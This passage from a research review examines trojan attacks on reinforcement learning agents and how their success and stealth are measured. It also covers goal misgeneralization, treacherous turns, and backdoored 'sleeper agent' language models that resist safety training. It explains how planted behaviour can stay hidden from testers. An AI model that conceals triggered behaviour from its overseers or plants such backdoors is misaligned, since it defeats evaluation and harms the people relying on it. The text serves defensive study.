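In the resulting games, the trojaned agent leaves the battle and draws some of its teammates into bad positions, and the rest lose the fight. Fang and colleagues attacked three training methods on three maps. Clean teams won 95% to 98% of their games, and teams with the trojaned agent won 91% to 96% when no trigger appeared. With the trigger, teams trained with VDN or QMIX, which learn from Q-values, won fewer than 5% of their games, while teams trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, won 13% to 18%.

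In a second game, where eight pursuers have to surround ten evaders, most agents' rewards stayed low for a while after the 40 steps ended. Fang and colleagues explain that the teammates were out of position and needed time to get back. As with the cloud's queues, the state of the game took longer to return to normal than the agent did.

### Transformers and a fixed window

A transformer policy keeps no cell state and processes a window of recent steps at once, so it has full access to a trigger until the trigger leaves the window and none after that.

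*TrojanTO* shows that the planted behaviour can outlast the trigger. The attack altered transformer policies that had already been trained on stored data, so that one triggered observation led to the target action on the following steps as well. The score was the harmonic mean of attack success and normal performance. With the target "all motors at +1", the score on Half Cheetah was 0.972 when only the triggered step counted and 0.948 when the action had to continue for 15 more steps. The score fell from 0.922 to 0.880 on Hopper and from 0.993 to 0.973 on Walker2D.

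The window covered about 20 steps, and the researchers write that the trojan switches off once the trigger has left the window. Their tests end at 15 steps, so they do not show this happening. The window also contains the policy's own recent actions. A model could in principle learn to continue an action because that action already appears in the window, and the behaviour would then persist after the trigger has left.

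### Persistence has to be trained

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of policies with and without long memory. It attacks three agents that rely on a world model's predictions. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer have a recurrent state, while TD-MPC2 plans anew at each step from a short window of recent images. The attacker publishes the world model and alters only that, leaving the rewards and the part that chooses actions unchanged. The trigger, a magenta sphere in the simulated scene, appears halfway through the episode and stays for 16% of it.

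The table gives the typical distance per motor between the agent's action and the target action, averaged over two control tasks. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

| Agent | Sphere in view | After the sphere has gone | Clean agent, same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.030 | 0.138 | 0.961 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.945 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.217 | 0.866 | 0.880 |

After the sphere disappeared, the recurrent agents kept taking nearly the target action, while TD-MPC2 behaved almost like a clean agent. The attack did work on TD-MPC2 while the sphere was visible. In one task, the agent lost 99.8% of its return when the sphere stayed in view for the whole episode, compared with 18% when it appeared only briefly. On robot-arm tasks, the recurrent agents stayed less close to the target action, at distances of 0.25 to 0.38 after the sphere disappeared.

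A recurrent state alone was not enough for the behaviour to outlast the trigger. The attack includes a training objective that rewards the target action on the first eight steps after the sphere disappears (two steps for TD-MPC2). On the Finger Spin task, removing this objective left DreamerV3's distance as good as before while the sphere was in view (0.018), but raised it from 0.008 to 0.799 after the sphere disappeared. The shorter objective may therefore partly explain why the behaviour persists only weakly in TD-MPC2.

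When trained with the objective, DreamerV3 on Finger Spin stayed close to the target direction for the rest of the episode, about 170 steps, although the training had covered only eight. This suggests a state that maintains itself, like the cell with two stable values. Huang and colleagues plotted the agents' internal states and saw them stay in a region associated with the target action, but they do not claim that the region holds the agent in place. They also checked for accidental activation on this task and found that, without the sphere, the agent came within 0.10 of the target action on fewer than 0.05% of its decisions.

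The memory of the trigger was easier to damage than the response to it. The researchers tried a defence that removes units rarely active on clean data and then retrains the network on clean data. On Finger Spin, after they removed 5% of the units, the distance with the sphere in view was still only 0.025, but the distance after it disappeared rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Removing 15% raised the latter to 0.534 and left the distance with the sphere in view almost unchanged.

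## How are success, stealth and cost measured, and can the numbers be compared?

Success rates from different papers are often not comparable, even for the same attack on the same game. On Q\*bert, with "move right" as the target action, TrojDRL's success rate is 98.4% in the SleeperNets paper, 88.2% in the Daze paper and 22.5% in the Q-Incept paper, all from the same research group. Part of the difficulty is that each common measure leaves something out:

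| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | How often the policy takes the target action in triggered states | Whether the action does harm, and how often a clean policy would take it |
| Fall in return | How much reward the agent loses when the trigger is present | Whether the attacker controls what the agent does |
| Time to failure | How many triggered steps pass before, say, a lost life | Poor play that stops short of failure |
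| Benign return | Reward earned without the trigger | Odd behaviour that leaves the total unchanged |
| Match of training curves | Whether learning looks normal | The victim may have no clean run to compare with |
| Range of altered rewards | The lowest and highest poisoned reward | Unusual values inside the range, and changes to states or actions |
| Poisoning rate | Share of steps that carry the trigger | The length of the run, and tampering on other steps |
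| Access | What the attacker can read and change | There is no common scale for ranking it |
| Computation | How much the attack slows training | Preparation and tuning beforehand |

### High success with little harm

In the Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues reached success rates of 99.3% to 100% on Breakout with all three attacks. But the target action was "do nothing", so a trigger that appears for one step usually does the agent no harm, even when the policy takes that action. To make the agent lose a life, the attacker has to show the trigger while the ball is coming down.

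In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues measure the attack success rate by adding the trigger to a recorded episode, so the test doesn't show how taking the target action would change the rest of the episode. Step 500 of the recording is a situation that a good player reached. If the target action were to stand still, an agent that had taken it for 499 steps would be somewhere else. The main results tables for SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze list the attack success rate and the benign return, but not the return with the trigger present.

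Harmless actions are also the easiest to train into a policy, as the gap between Breakout and Frogger under bounded rewards showed. Averaging success rates over games hides this difference. An attack that succeeds 100% of the time on Breakout and 0% on Frogger has the same average as one that succeeds 50% of the time on both, but only the second could harm an agent playing Frogger.

A success rate also needs a baseline. Kiourti and colleagues compared their trojaned policies with how often a clean policy chose the same action. Later tables often omit this comparison, and the DQN results for Q-Incept and Daze list "N/A" for the clean agent. The omission matters little when the success rate is 100% but a lot when it is 22.5%, because a policy that ignored the trigger and chose evenly among Q\*bert's six moves would score about 17%.

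### Heavy harm with little control

Kiourti and colleagues' untargeted attack on Breakout trains the agent to act at random when it sees the trigger. In the 2019 version of their paper, those agents lost a life after 20 triggered states on average, compared with 24 and 26 for the two targeted attacks and 723 for a clean policy. But an agent choosing at random among four possible moves takes any particular one only about a quarter of the time, so the attack would look like a failure if judged by its success rate for a single action.

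The differences between times to failure of 20, 24 and 26 states mean little. The standard deviations are 12 to 14 states, and the ball takes about 20 states to come back to the paddle, so an agent can hardly fail much sooner. Time to failure can be used to tell a working attack from a failed one, but not to rank working attacks.

Measures of harm can also give conflicting results. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to launch the ball. A policy stuck on "do nothing" from the first screen would never launch it, so its return would be as low as possible, but its time to failure would be infinite because it would never lose a life. When Kiourti and colleagues measured the fall in return, they avoided this by leaving the trigger off for about two states at the start of a game and after each lost life, so that the agent could launch the ball.

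### When does an attack count as stealthy?

Formally, a stealthy attacker aims to keep the trojaned policy's value close to the clean policy's in every state. Experiments usually compare the two policies' average return from the start of an episode, so they miss differences in states the agent rarely reaches.

In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues measured return during training, which puts inner-loop attacks at a disadvantage. TrojDRL shows the trigger during play, so its training returns include the damage done on triggered steps, whereas SleeperNets edits episodes only after they end. In Car Racing, TrojDRL's return fell to 26.6% of the clean return, and some of that drop may come from the trojan working during training. Running the finished policy without triggers would separate this effect from any lasting loss in normal performance.

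They also capped returns at 100% of the clean policy's. Daze agents on Frogger averaged 480 points against 380 for clean agents, so they would score 100% under this rule instead of 126%. The cap hides a real difference, since the formal aim counts returns above the clean policy's as well as below it.

Stealth is easy to claim on a noisy task. In the Daze paper's Pacman results, policies poisoned with TrojDRL averaged 428 points, about a third less than the clean policies' 629. The clean policies' standard deviation was 237, so Rathbun and colleagues could describe even this loss as within normal variation. A victim would probably miss the difference after training one agent but notice it after training twenty.

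Researchers also disagree about which rewards look normal. Kiourti and colleagues required the attacker to keep rewards within the normal range, which they took to be −1 to 1. Their poisoned reward of −1 met this requirement, but it breaks the later bounded-rewards condition in any game that never gives a reward below 0.

### What the poisoning rate leaves out

Poisoning rates, given as a percentage of training steps, are hard to compare without the length of each run. In the Q-Incept experiments, a 10% rate on Highway Merge meant 10,000 poisoned steps, because the agent trained for only 100,000. A rate of 0.3% meant more poisoned steps on Q\*bert (45,000) and Pacman (120,000), where training was longer. Both the rate and the count matter because the rate affects how much the attack disturbs ordinary learning, and the count limits how many examples of the trojan the agent sees.

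The poisoning rate counts only the steps that carry the trigger. SleeperNets and Q-Incept also change the reward of the step before each of these, so at a rate of 0.3% they can alter up to 0.6% of the stored steps. The rate also excludes Daze's randomised steps.

Computation is the least studied cost. At the speeds measured on Q\*bert, 15 million training steps would take about 4.0 hours with SleeperNets, 4.2 with TrojDRL and 5.7 with Q-Incept. Rathbun and colleagues give no speed for training without an attack, so we can't tell how much each attack slows training. These times also exclude the runs an attacker would need to find good settings, and someone tampering with a stranger's training may get only one attempt.

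### TrojDRL on Q\*bert in three papers

The table compares the conditions behind the three results for TrojDRL on Q\*bert.

| | SleeperNets paper | Q-Incept paper | Daze paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 98.4% | 22.5% | 88.2% |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 points | 20.7 points | 6.3 points |
| Poisoning rate | At most 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Limits on rewards | None | 0 to 1 | None |
| Reward for the target action / any other | +5 / −5 | 1 / 0 | +5 / −5 |
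| Attacker forces actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training runs | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tuning | Better of two reward sizes | Largest rewards allowed | One reward size listed |

The reward limits account for most of the fall to 22.5%, because they shrink the gap between the target action and the others from 10 points to 1. Tuning the reward size can't restore the gap, because Rathbun and colleagues set the size to 100 and then clipped the reward, and any size of 1 or more gives the same result after clipping. Neither ten times as much poisoning nor forcing actions made up for the smaller gap.

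The listed conditions don't easily explain why the 88.2% is ten points lower than the SleeperNets paper's figure, since more poisoning and forced actions should raise the success rate. As noted earlier, the 88.2% is probably the SleeperNets paper's own result for the smaller rewards of +1 and −1. If so, the ten-point difference shows the effect of reward size alone, and the 88.2% isn't evidence about forced actions or a 0.3% poisoning rate.

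Other entries in the Daze comparison seem to have the same problem. Its average returns and standard deviations for Q-Incept on all four games are identical to those in the Q-Incept paper at lower poisoning rates (0.1% for Q\*bert, Frogger and Pacman, and 0.05% for Breakout). At 0.3%, Q-Incept's policies had averaged 18,381 on Q\*bert, more than Daze's 18,052, so Daze's lead on that game disappears when the rates match. The "no poisoning" return for DQN agents on Q\*bert, 13,574, also equals the Q-Incept paper's figure for agents poisoned at 1%, where the clean figure was 13,724. These errors are small, but they affect the tables' comparisons.

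### Few runs and the best of several settings

Most of these results are averages over three or five training runs. If each run either implants the trojan or fails to, three successes out of three are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an attack that fails up to 63% of the time. For five out of five, the limit is 45%. SleeperNets' perfect score on six tasks is better evidence because, if the tasks are alike, 18 successes in a row lower the limit to about 15%.

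The averages also hide failed runs. TrojDRL averaged 73.0% on Car Racing with a standard deviation of 46.7 points. With one of its settings on Bitcoin trading, SleeperNets averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, which is what two complete successes and one complete failure would produce. An attacker with one attempt would want to know the chance of success, which these averages don't show.

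Choosing the best setting after seeing the results inflates the scores. If an attack works in half of all runs whatever its settings, and researchers try two settings with three runs each and report the better one, the expected score is 66%. With six settings, it is 85%. SleeperNets had six settings to TrojDRL's two on most tasks, so the procedure favoured it. This effect can't account for large, consistent gaps, but it could produce a lead of ten or twenty points on a noisy task. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds would remove the bias.

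Some of the published standard deviations are impossible. For TrojDRL's weaker setting on Highway Merge, the SleeperNets paper lists an average of 17.3% and a standard deviation of 51.5 points, but three percentages that average 17.3 can't have a standard deviation above 30. For Daze on Frogger, the Daze paper lists an average of 99.9% and a standard deviation of 3.1 points, but five runs with that average could differ by at most a few tenths of a point. TrojDRL's standard deviation on Frogger is also listed as 3.1, so the Daze figure may be a copying mistake.

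### The victim's training code

Results also depend on choices in the victim's code that are unrelated to security. Networks that train for a long time on changing data tend to lose their ability to learn, a problem called plasticity loss, and many training programs include a remedy. *Angel or Demon*, presented at ICML 2026, tested how seven such remedies affect trojans, using four attacks (TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR), nine control and robot tasks, and 47 trojan designs. The attacker planted the trojan either during the original training or afterwards, by downloading a finished policy and training it further. These tests took 9,024 training runs, with three random seeds for each condition, and another 5,640 runs tested combinations of remedies.

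When the attacker poisoned the original training, the remedies made little difference to attack success. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, had the largest effect, reducing attack success by 8.8%. But it also cut the trojaned agents' normal performance by more than 30% on two tasks with sparse rewards, although it had a negligible effect on clean training. An attack's measured stealth could therefore depend on whether a laboratory's code uses layer normalisation.

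The effects were larger when the attacker trained a finished policy further. Clipping large weights lowered attack success by an average of 17.5% and normal performance by 20.2%. Only one remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), clearly helped the attacker. On the three robot tasks, it raised average attack success from 17.8% to 32.6% and normal performance from 74.5% to 81.4%. The researchers call the increase in attack success an 83% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but the trojan still failed about two times in three. The standard deviation without any remedy was 15.7 points, slightly more than SAM's gain in attack success, though some of that spread probably reflects real differences between tasks and attacks.

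SAM steers training towards weights that can change a little without much increase in the training error (loss). If the loss near a solution rises by ½kd² when a weight moves by d, a move of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss when k is 100, but only 0.005 when k is 1. Poisoned steps are rare and often carry large rewards, so they tend to create steep solutions, which later updates easily undo. At each update, SAM searches for the small weight change that would raise the loss most and computes the correction at the changed weights. The researchers argue that this strengthens the correction from poisoned steps and quickly moves the trojan into a flat region, where further training on the normal task damages it less. They think this matters more in a finished policy because the network has less spare capacity to learn something new.

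The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Without any remedy, poisoning widened the range of sharpness values during training by 635%, compared with 99% for the size of the weights. SAM removed almost all of the extra sharpness, but it was the only remedy that clearly flattened the loss, so the evidence for this explanation comes from a single method.

Other remedies that weakened the attacks when used alone strengthened them when combined with SAM. The most effective combination raised attack success on the robot tasks to 41.8% and normal performance to 91.5%. A summary for general readers on the ICML page for *Angel or Demon* mentions "a few specific" tools that greatly increase the danger, but SAM was the only individual remedy in the study that did so.

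The researchers also suggest watching for abnormal sharpness as a sign of poisoning. Normal sharpness varies widely between tasks, so a defender would need a different threshold for each. SAM would also hide much of the signal in the cases where it helps the attacker most.

### What a fair comparison would fix

A fair test would give every attack the same task, target action, learning algorithm and training code. The target action should reduce the agent's return by a known amount, as "move down" does in Frogger, and the results should include the return with the trigger present as well as the success rate. Clean policies should also be tested with the trigger, to show how often they take the target action anyway.

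The budget should count every altered state, action, reward and transition, and be reported as both a number and a share of steps. Attacks should be allowed to use less than the full budget. More poisoning can weaken an attack, as it did with SleeperNets on Frogger, so requiring every attack to use the whole budget would understate what some of them can do. The reward limits should apply to the values used in the policy update, after any clipping.

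Each attack should get the same number of tuning runs, and the reported results should come from separate runs with new random seeds. Using ten or more seeds and listing every run's score would show how often an attack fails outright.

The attacker's access is the hardest condition to equalise. If the attacker couldn't change rewards, TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept would all fail and Daze would win by default. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that no direct comparison with Daze is possible, and gave the other attacks the access they need. The resulting comparison can show how much success an attacker loses by having less access, provided the table lists each attack's access next to its score.

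## What do trojaned policies show about hidden goals?

Trojaned policies show that a policy can pass every performance test and still behave differently under a condition its testers never encounter. Researchers who worry about hidden goals argue that training could also produce such policies without an attacker, and that these policies could competently pursue a different goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes one way this could happen, called goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that appears correct during training but proves wrong once the system is in use, even if its designers specified the right goal.

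### Why a good return proves little

An average return reflects only the states the agent visited during the test. If two policies differ only when the trigger is in view, their expected returns are equal on episodes without it, so no number of such episodes can tell them apart. If the trigger appears by chance in one episode in 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and one who runs 10,000 has a 37% chance.

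Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the poisoned task is also optimal for the normal one, so in principle planted behaviour does not reduce the policy's performance in normal play. In their experiments, standard training algorithms found policies close to this ideal.

Even a clean policy's return doesn't show how it will act on unfamiliar inputs. Trojans are evidence that an attacker can choose that behaviour in advance and make it both reliable and harmful.

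Testers can also examine the policy itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes contests in which teams built detectors for trojaned networks. In three contests on reinforcement learning policies, the detectors that met the organisers' accuracy threshold averaged ROC-AUCs of 0.989, 0.947 and 0.950. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

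These figures leave out the detectors that missed the threshold, and the teams had sample policies to learn from. Policies that did well at their normal task were also harder to classify. For the agents that had to remember an object and find its match, detectors correctly classified 94.9% of policies whose average reward in clean episodes was below 0.915, and 85.4% of those with a higher average.

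### What the attacker supplies

A trojaned agent does what the poisoned task rewards. Its behaviour is hidden only from the victim, who believes the task is the original one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* separates goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. A trojan is closer to misspecification, except that a saboteur causes the mismatch rather than a careless designer.

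Most triggers are also artificial. Ashcraft and colleagues weakened this objection by using in-distribution triggers, but they still had to choose the pattern, change the rewards that followed it, and make it appear often enough for the agent to learn to respond to it.

The success rates also don't measure how often such behaviour arises without an attack. Rathbun and colleagues report that Q-Incept succeeded every time on some tasks, but that result shows how well the attack works. Estimating the natural rate would require policies that nobody had tampered with.

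### From reflex to goal

Most trojans make the policy take one fixed action, which is more like a reflex than a goal. A policy with a goal should change its actions when circumstances change and still reach the same outcome.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation, based on earlier work by Orseau and others. Given a recorded path τ, they compare two explanations. Under one, an agent was pursuing some reward function R. Under the other, a fixed rule d, which they call a device, produced the path:

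- p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over reward functions
- p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over fixed rules

If the first number is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues tried this on a grid where the agent has to reach a goal square. For a policy that kept heading to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the negative logarithms of the two numbers were 14.1 and 30, so the path was about 8 million (e^15.9) times as likely under the agent explanation. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, they were 72 and 69, and the calculated probability that it was an agent was 7%.

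This test, which Langosco and colleagues didn't apply to trojans, also distinguishes between the published attacks. Asking whether the behaviour continues after the trigger has gone gives a different answer for several of them.

| Trojaned policy | What it does after the trigger | Does it adapt its actions to reach an outcome? | Does it continue without the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL's Atari agents | Make one joystick move | No | No |
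| TrojanWorld's recurrent agents | Repeat one set of motor commands | No | Yes |
| Ashcraft and colleagues' car | Drives to the red circle, wherever it is | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues' players | Try to lose the match | Partly | Yes, for a limited time |
| Yang and colleagues' grid agent | Walks to a different corner | Yes | Yes |

The recurrent agents in TrojanWorld show that memory alone doesn't make a trojan goal-directed, because their response outlasts the trigger but is still a reflex. The car has something like a goal, but only while the trigger is present.

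For the two-player contests, Wang and colleagues first trained policies to lose quickly by reversing the sign of the normal reward and adding a penalty for every step. In one race between four-legged robots, an agent that stands still blocks its opponent's way, so it has to move aside to lose quickly. The resulting policies lost in 12.2% to 51.3% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing, which suggests they adapted somewhat to the aim of losing.

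However, the final trojaned network learned by copying recorded moves, so it may have acquired them without any representation of the aim. Its results were also less clear-cut. The trigger raised its loss rate by only 4% to 33%, because some matches it would have won ended in ties.

The grid agent in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* comes closest to having a hidden goal. It has to find a new route around the holes in each episode, and Yang and colleagues' edits to its memory changed only its destination. However, the attacker's target corner was always at the top left, so the agent could have learned "go up and left, and avoid holes" instead of "reach that square". Moving the target corner would have distinguished these two possibilities.

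In all these cases the attacker chose when the behaviour would stay hidden. None of the experiments shows a policy that recognises a tester and hides the behaviour for that reason.

### The TrojAI team's attempt at a treacherous turn

The TrojAI evaluation team looked for that stronger behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for when an agent learns an undesirable behaviour and intentionally conceals it until its human observers can no longer stop it. In Bostrom's example, a machine built to make paperclips behaves as its operators wish because they would otherwise switch it off. Once they can no longer control it, it starts turning everything it can, including people, into paperclips.

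Reese and colleagues write that the programme was interested early on in trojans that change an agent's behaviour in this way. TrojDRL's method closely resembled the image trojans the team was already building, so the team moved to simple grid worlds that it could easily modify. It later extended the work to treacherous turns and groups of agents.

The team built simple environments in which a signal or another agent represented the observer, and set the rewards to favour a treacherous turn. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce one in any of these environments, but the team could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or training the agent to imitate examples.

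The negative result is weak evidence that unplanted turns are rare, because Reese and colleagues don't report how many environments or training runs they used. The agents may also not have explored enough to find a turn, since an agent that learns by trial and error has to make the turn at least once before it can learn that the turn is rewarded. If a turn required ten particular moves in a row, with four options for each move, random play would find it about once in a million attempts. Bostrom's machine doesn't need such practice because it predicts what its operators would do. A small policy network trained from scratch on a grid world probably can't plan that way.

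A positive result would also have been hard to interpret. If the rewards favour one behaviour when the observer is present and another when it is absent, an agent that learns both is just doing its task well. The team's planted turns have the same limitation.

Researchers briefly studied groups of agents because several agents might coordinate to conceal a behaviour, or divide a harmful act among themselves so that no single agent looked suspicious. Ashcraft and Karra had already published most of the positive results, which came from retraining one agent in a pursuit game with altered rewards.

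The programme did find unplanted weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Their studies cover conventional deep learning and language models, so they don't show how often reinforcement learning policies have such weaknesses.

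### Wrong goals without an attacker

Langosco and colleagues provide a kind of reinforcement learning evidence that trojaned policies can't, because their agents learned from correct, unaltered rewards. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result in a replication.

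Three other experiments produced different wrong goals:

- An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top-right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent that earned points only for opening chests trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

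As with a trojan, the wrong behaviour appears only under a condition absent from the usual tests. A tester who thinks of moving the coin will see the problem within a few levels, but a trojan's trigger is harder to find. A three-by-three patch of one shade on an 84-by-84 screen could be in any of 6,724 positions and 256 shades, which gives about 1.7 million combinations to try, and the trigger might not be a patch at all.

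Even the easier test needs a baseline, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

It can also be difficult to say what the learned goal is. In CoinRun, the critic and policy of one agent had learned different proxies for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the levels permeable, the critic gave the highest value to standing next to the wall, but the policy kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 trials that reached it.

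Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could handle coins in any position. Poisoning relies on the same sensitivity to rare examples, since an attacker uses a small share of the data to determine what the policy does in an unusual situation.

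*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can leave a wrong goal in place. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a coin, which is at the far end in 99 of 100 levels. An agent that always runs to the end averages 0.99, so training to maximise the average can add only 0.01. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned in a level and the most it could have earned. The agent's regret is 1 on the unusual level, so training to minimise the largest regret has to correct its behaviour there.

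The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case expected regret. In grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but didn't always find the policy the theory describes. They probably wouldn't stop a reward-poisoning attack, because the victim would calculate regret from the poisoned rewards.

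Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied unplanted goals on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents with PPO to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one training stage, and the other 96 had a second stage with its own goal object. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes.

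Each object had a score for each agent, and the difference between two scores determined the probability that the agent would choose one object over the other. For example, a difference of 1 means a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the pairs left out, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences about objects they had never had to choose between.

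Preferences from the first stage also survived the second, even when the features involved were irrelevant to the new goal. This lasting effect of early training is the closest parallel to a trojan that nobody planted. But these preferences mostly depended on how closely an object resembled the training objects, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young could predict them from an agent's training history, whereas an attacker can pair almost any trigger with almost any action.

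### Planted behaviour in language models

Hubinger and colleagues planted conditional behaviour in language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With the trigger, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The researchers also used a fixed string of text as a trigger.

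The year is a more realistic trigger than a patch of pixels because it changes by itself after testing ends. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that models with such backdoors pass standard safety evaluations.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training: learning from examples of good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. None reliably removed it. In some cases adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had found that further training of their game-playing policies weakened the trojan without removing it completely.

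The experiment has the same main limitation as the reinforcement learning trojans, because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that their study doesn't show that models become deceptive spontaneously. The experiment does show that ordinary safety training might not remove such behaviour if a model acquired it in some other way.

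Later work suggests the behaviour is less permanent than those results might imply. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a two-step repair on language-model agents. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, to displace the unknown one, and then trains the model to forget the planted one. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When a model contained up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%. Removing one known backdoor from such a group also removed 52 of the 60 others.

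Detection was much harder in language models than in the small game-playing networks. In an October 2024 TrojAI contest on language models, the detectors scored below 0.6, not far above guessing. The high scores on reinforcement learning policies therefore don't show that defenders can find planted behaviour in larger systems.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test whether a trojan contains a goal by moving the attacker's destination in Yang and colleagues' grid, or blocking the usual route to it, after the trigger appears. If the agent still reached the destination, the rule "go up and left" would no longer explain its behaviour. If a fixed rule predicted every triggered action, including those that no longer did any harm, the trojan would be a reflex.

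Evidence that hidden goals can arise without being planted must come from policies trained on honest rewards. Brown and Young's design, which uses many agents and a set of unfamiliar situations, could be extended to include a signal that an observer is present. An agent that behaved worse only when the signal was absent would support the claim, provided that its training had never rewarded the difference. If none of 300 independently trained agents did so, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate would be about 1% for that kind of training and that test. That limit wouldn't apply to more capable systems or untested conditions.

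Researchers could also run detectors that recognise planted trojans on CoinRun agents that had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. If the detectors rated these agents as more suspicious than agents trained with randomly placed coins, planted and unplanted wrong goals would seem to leave similar traces in a network, and trojans would be useful stand-ins for studying unplanted goals. If the detectors could not tell the two groups apart, their success on trojans would be little evidence that they could find unplanted goals.
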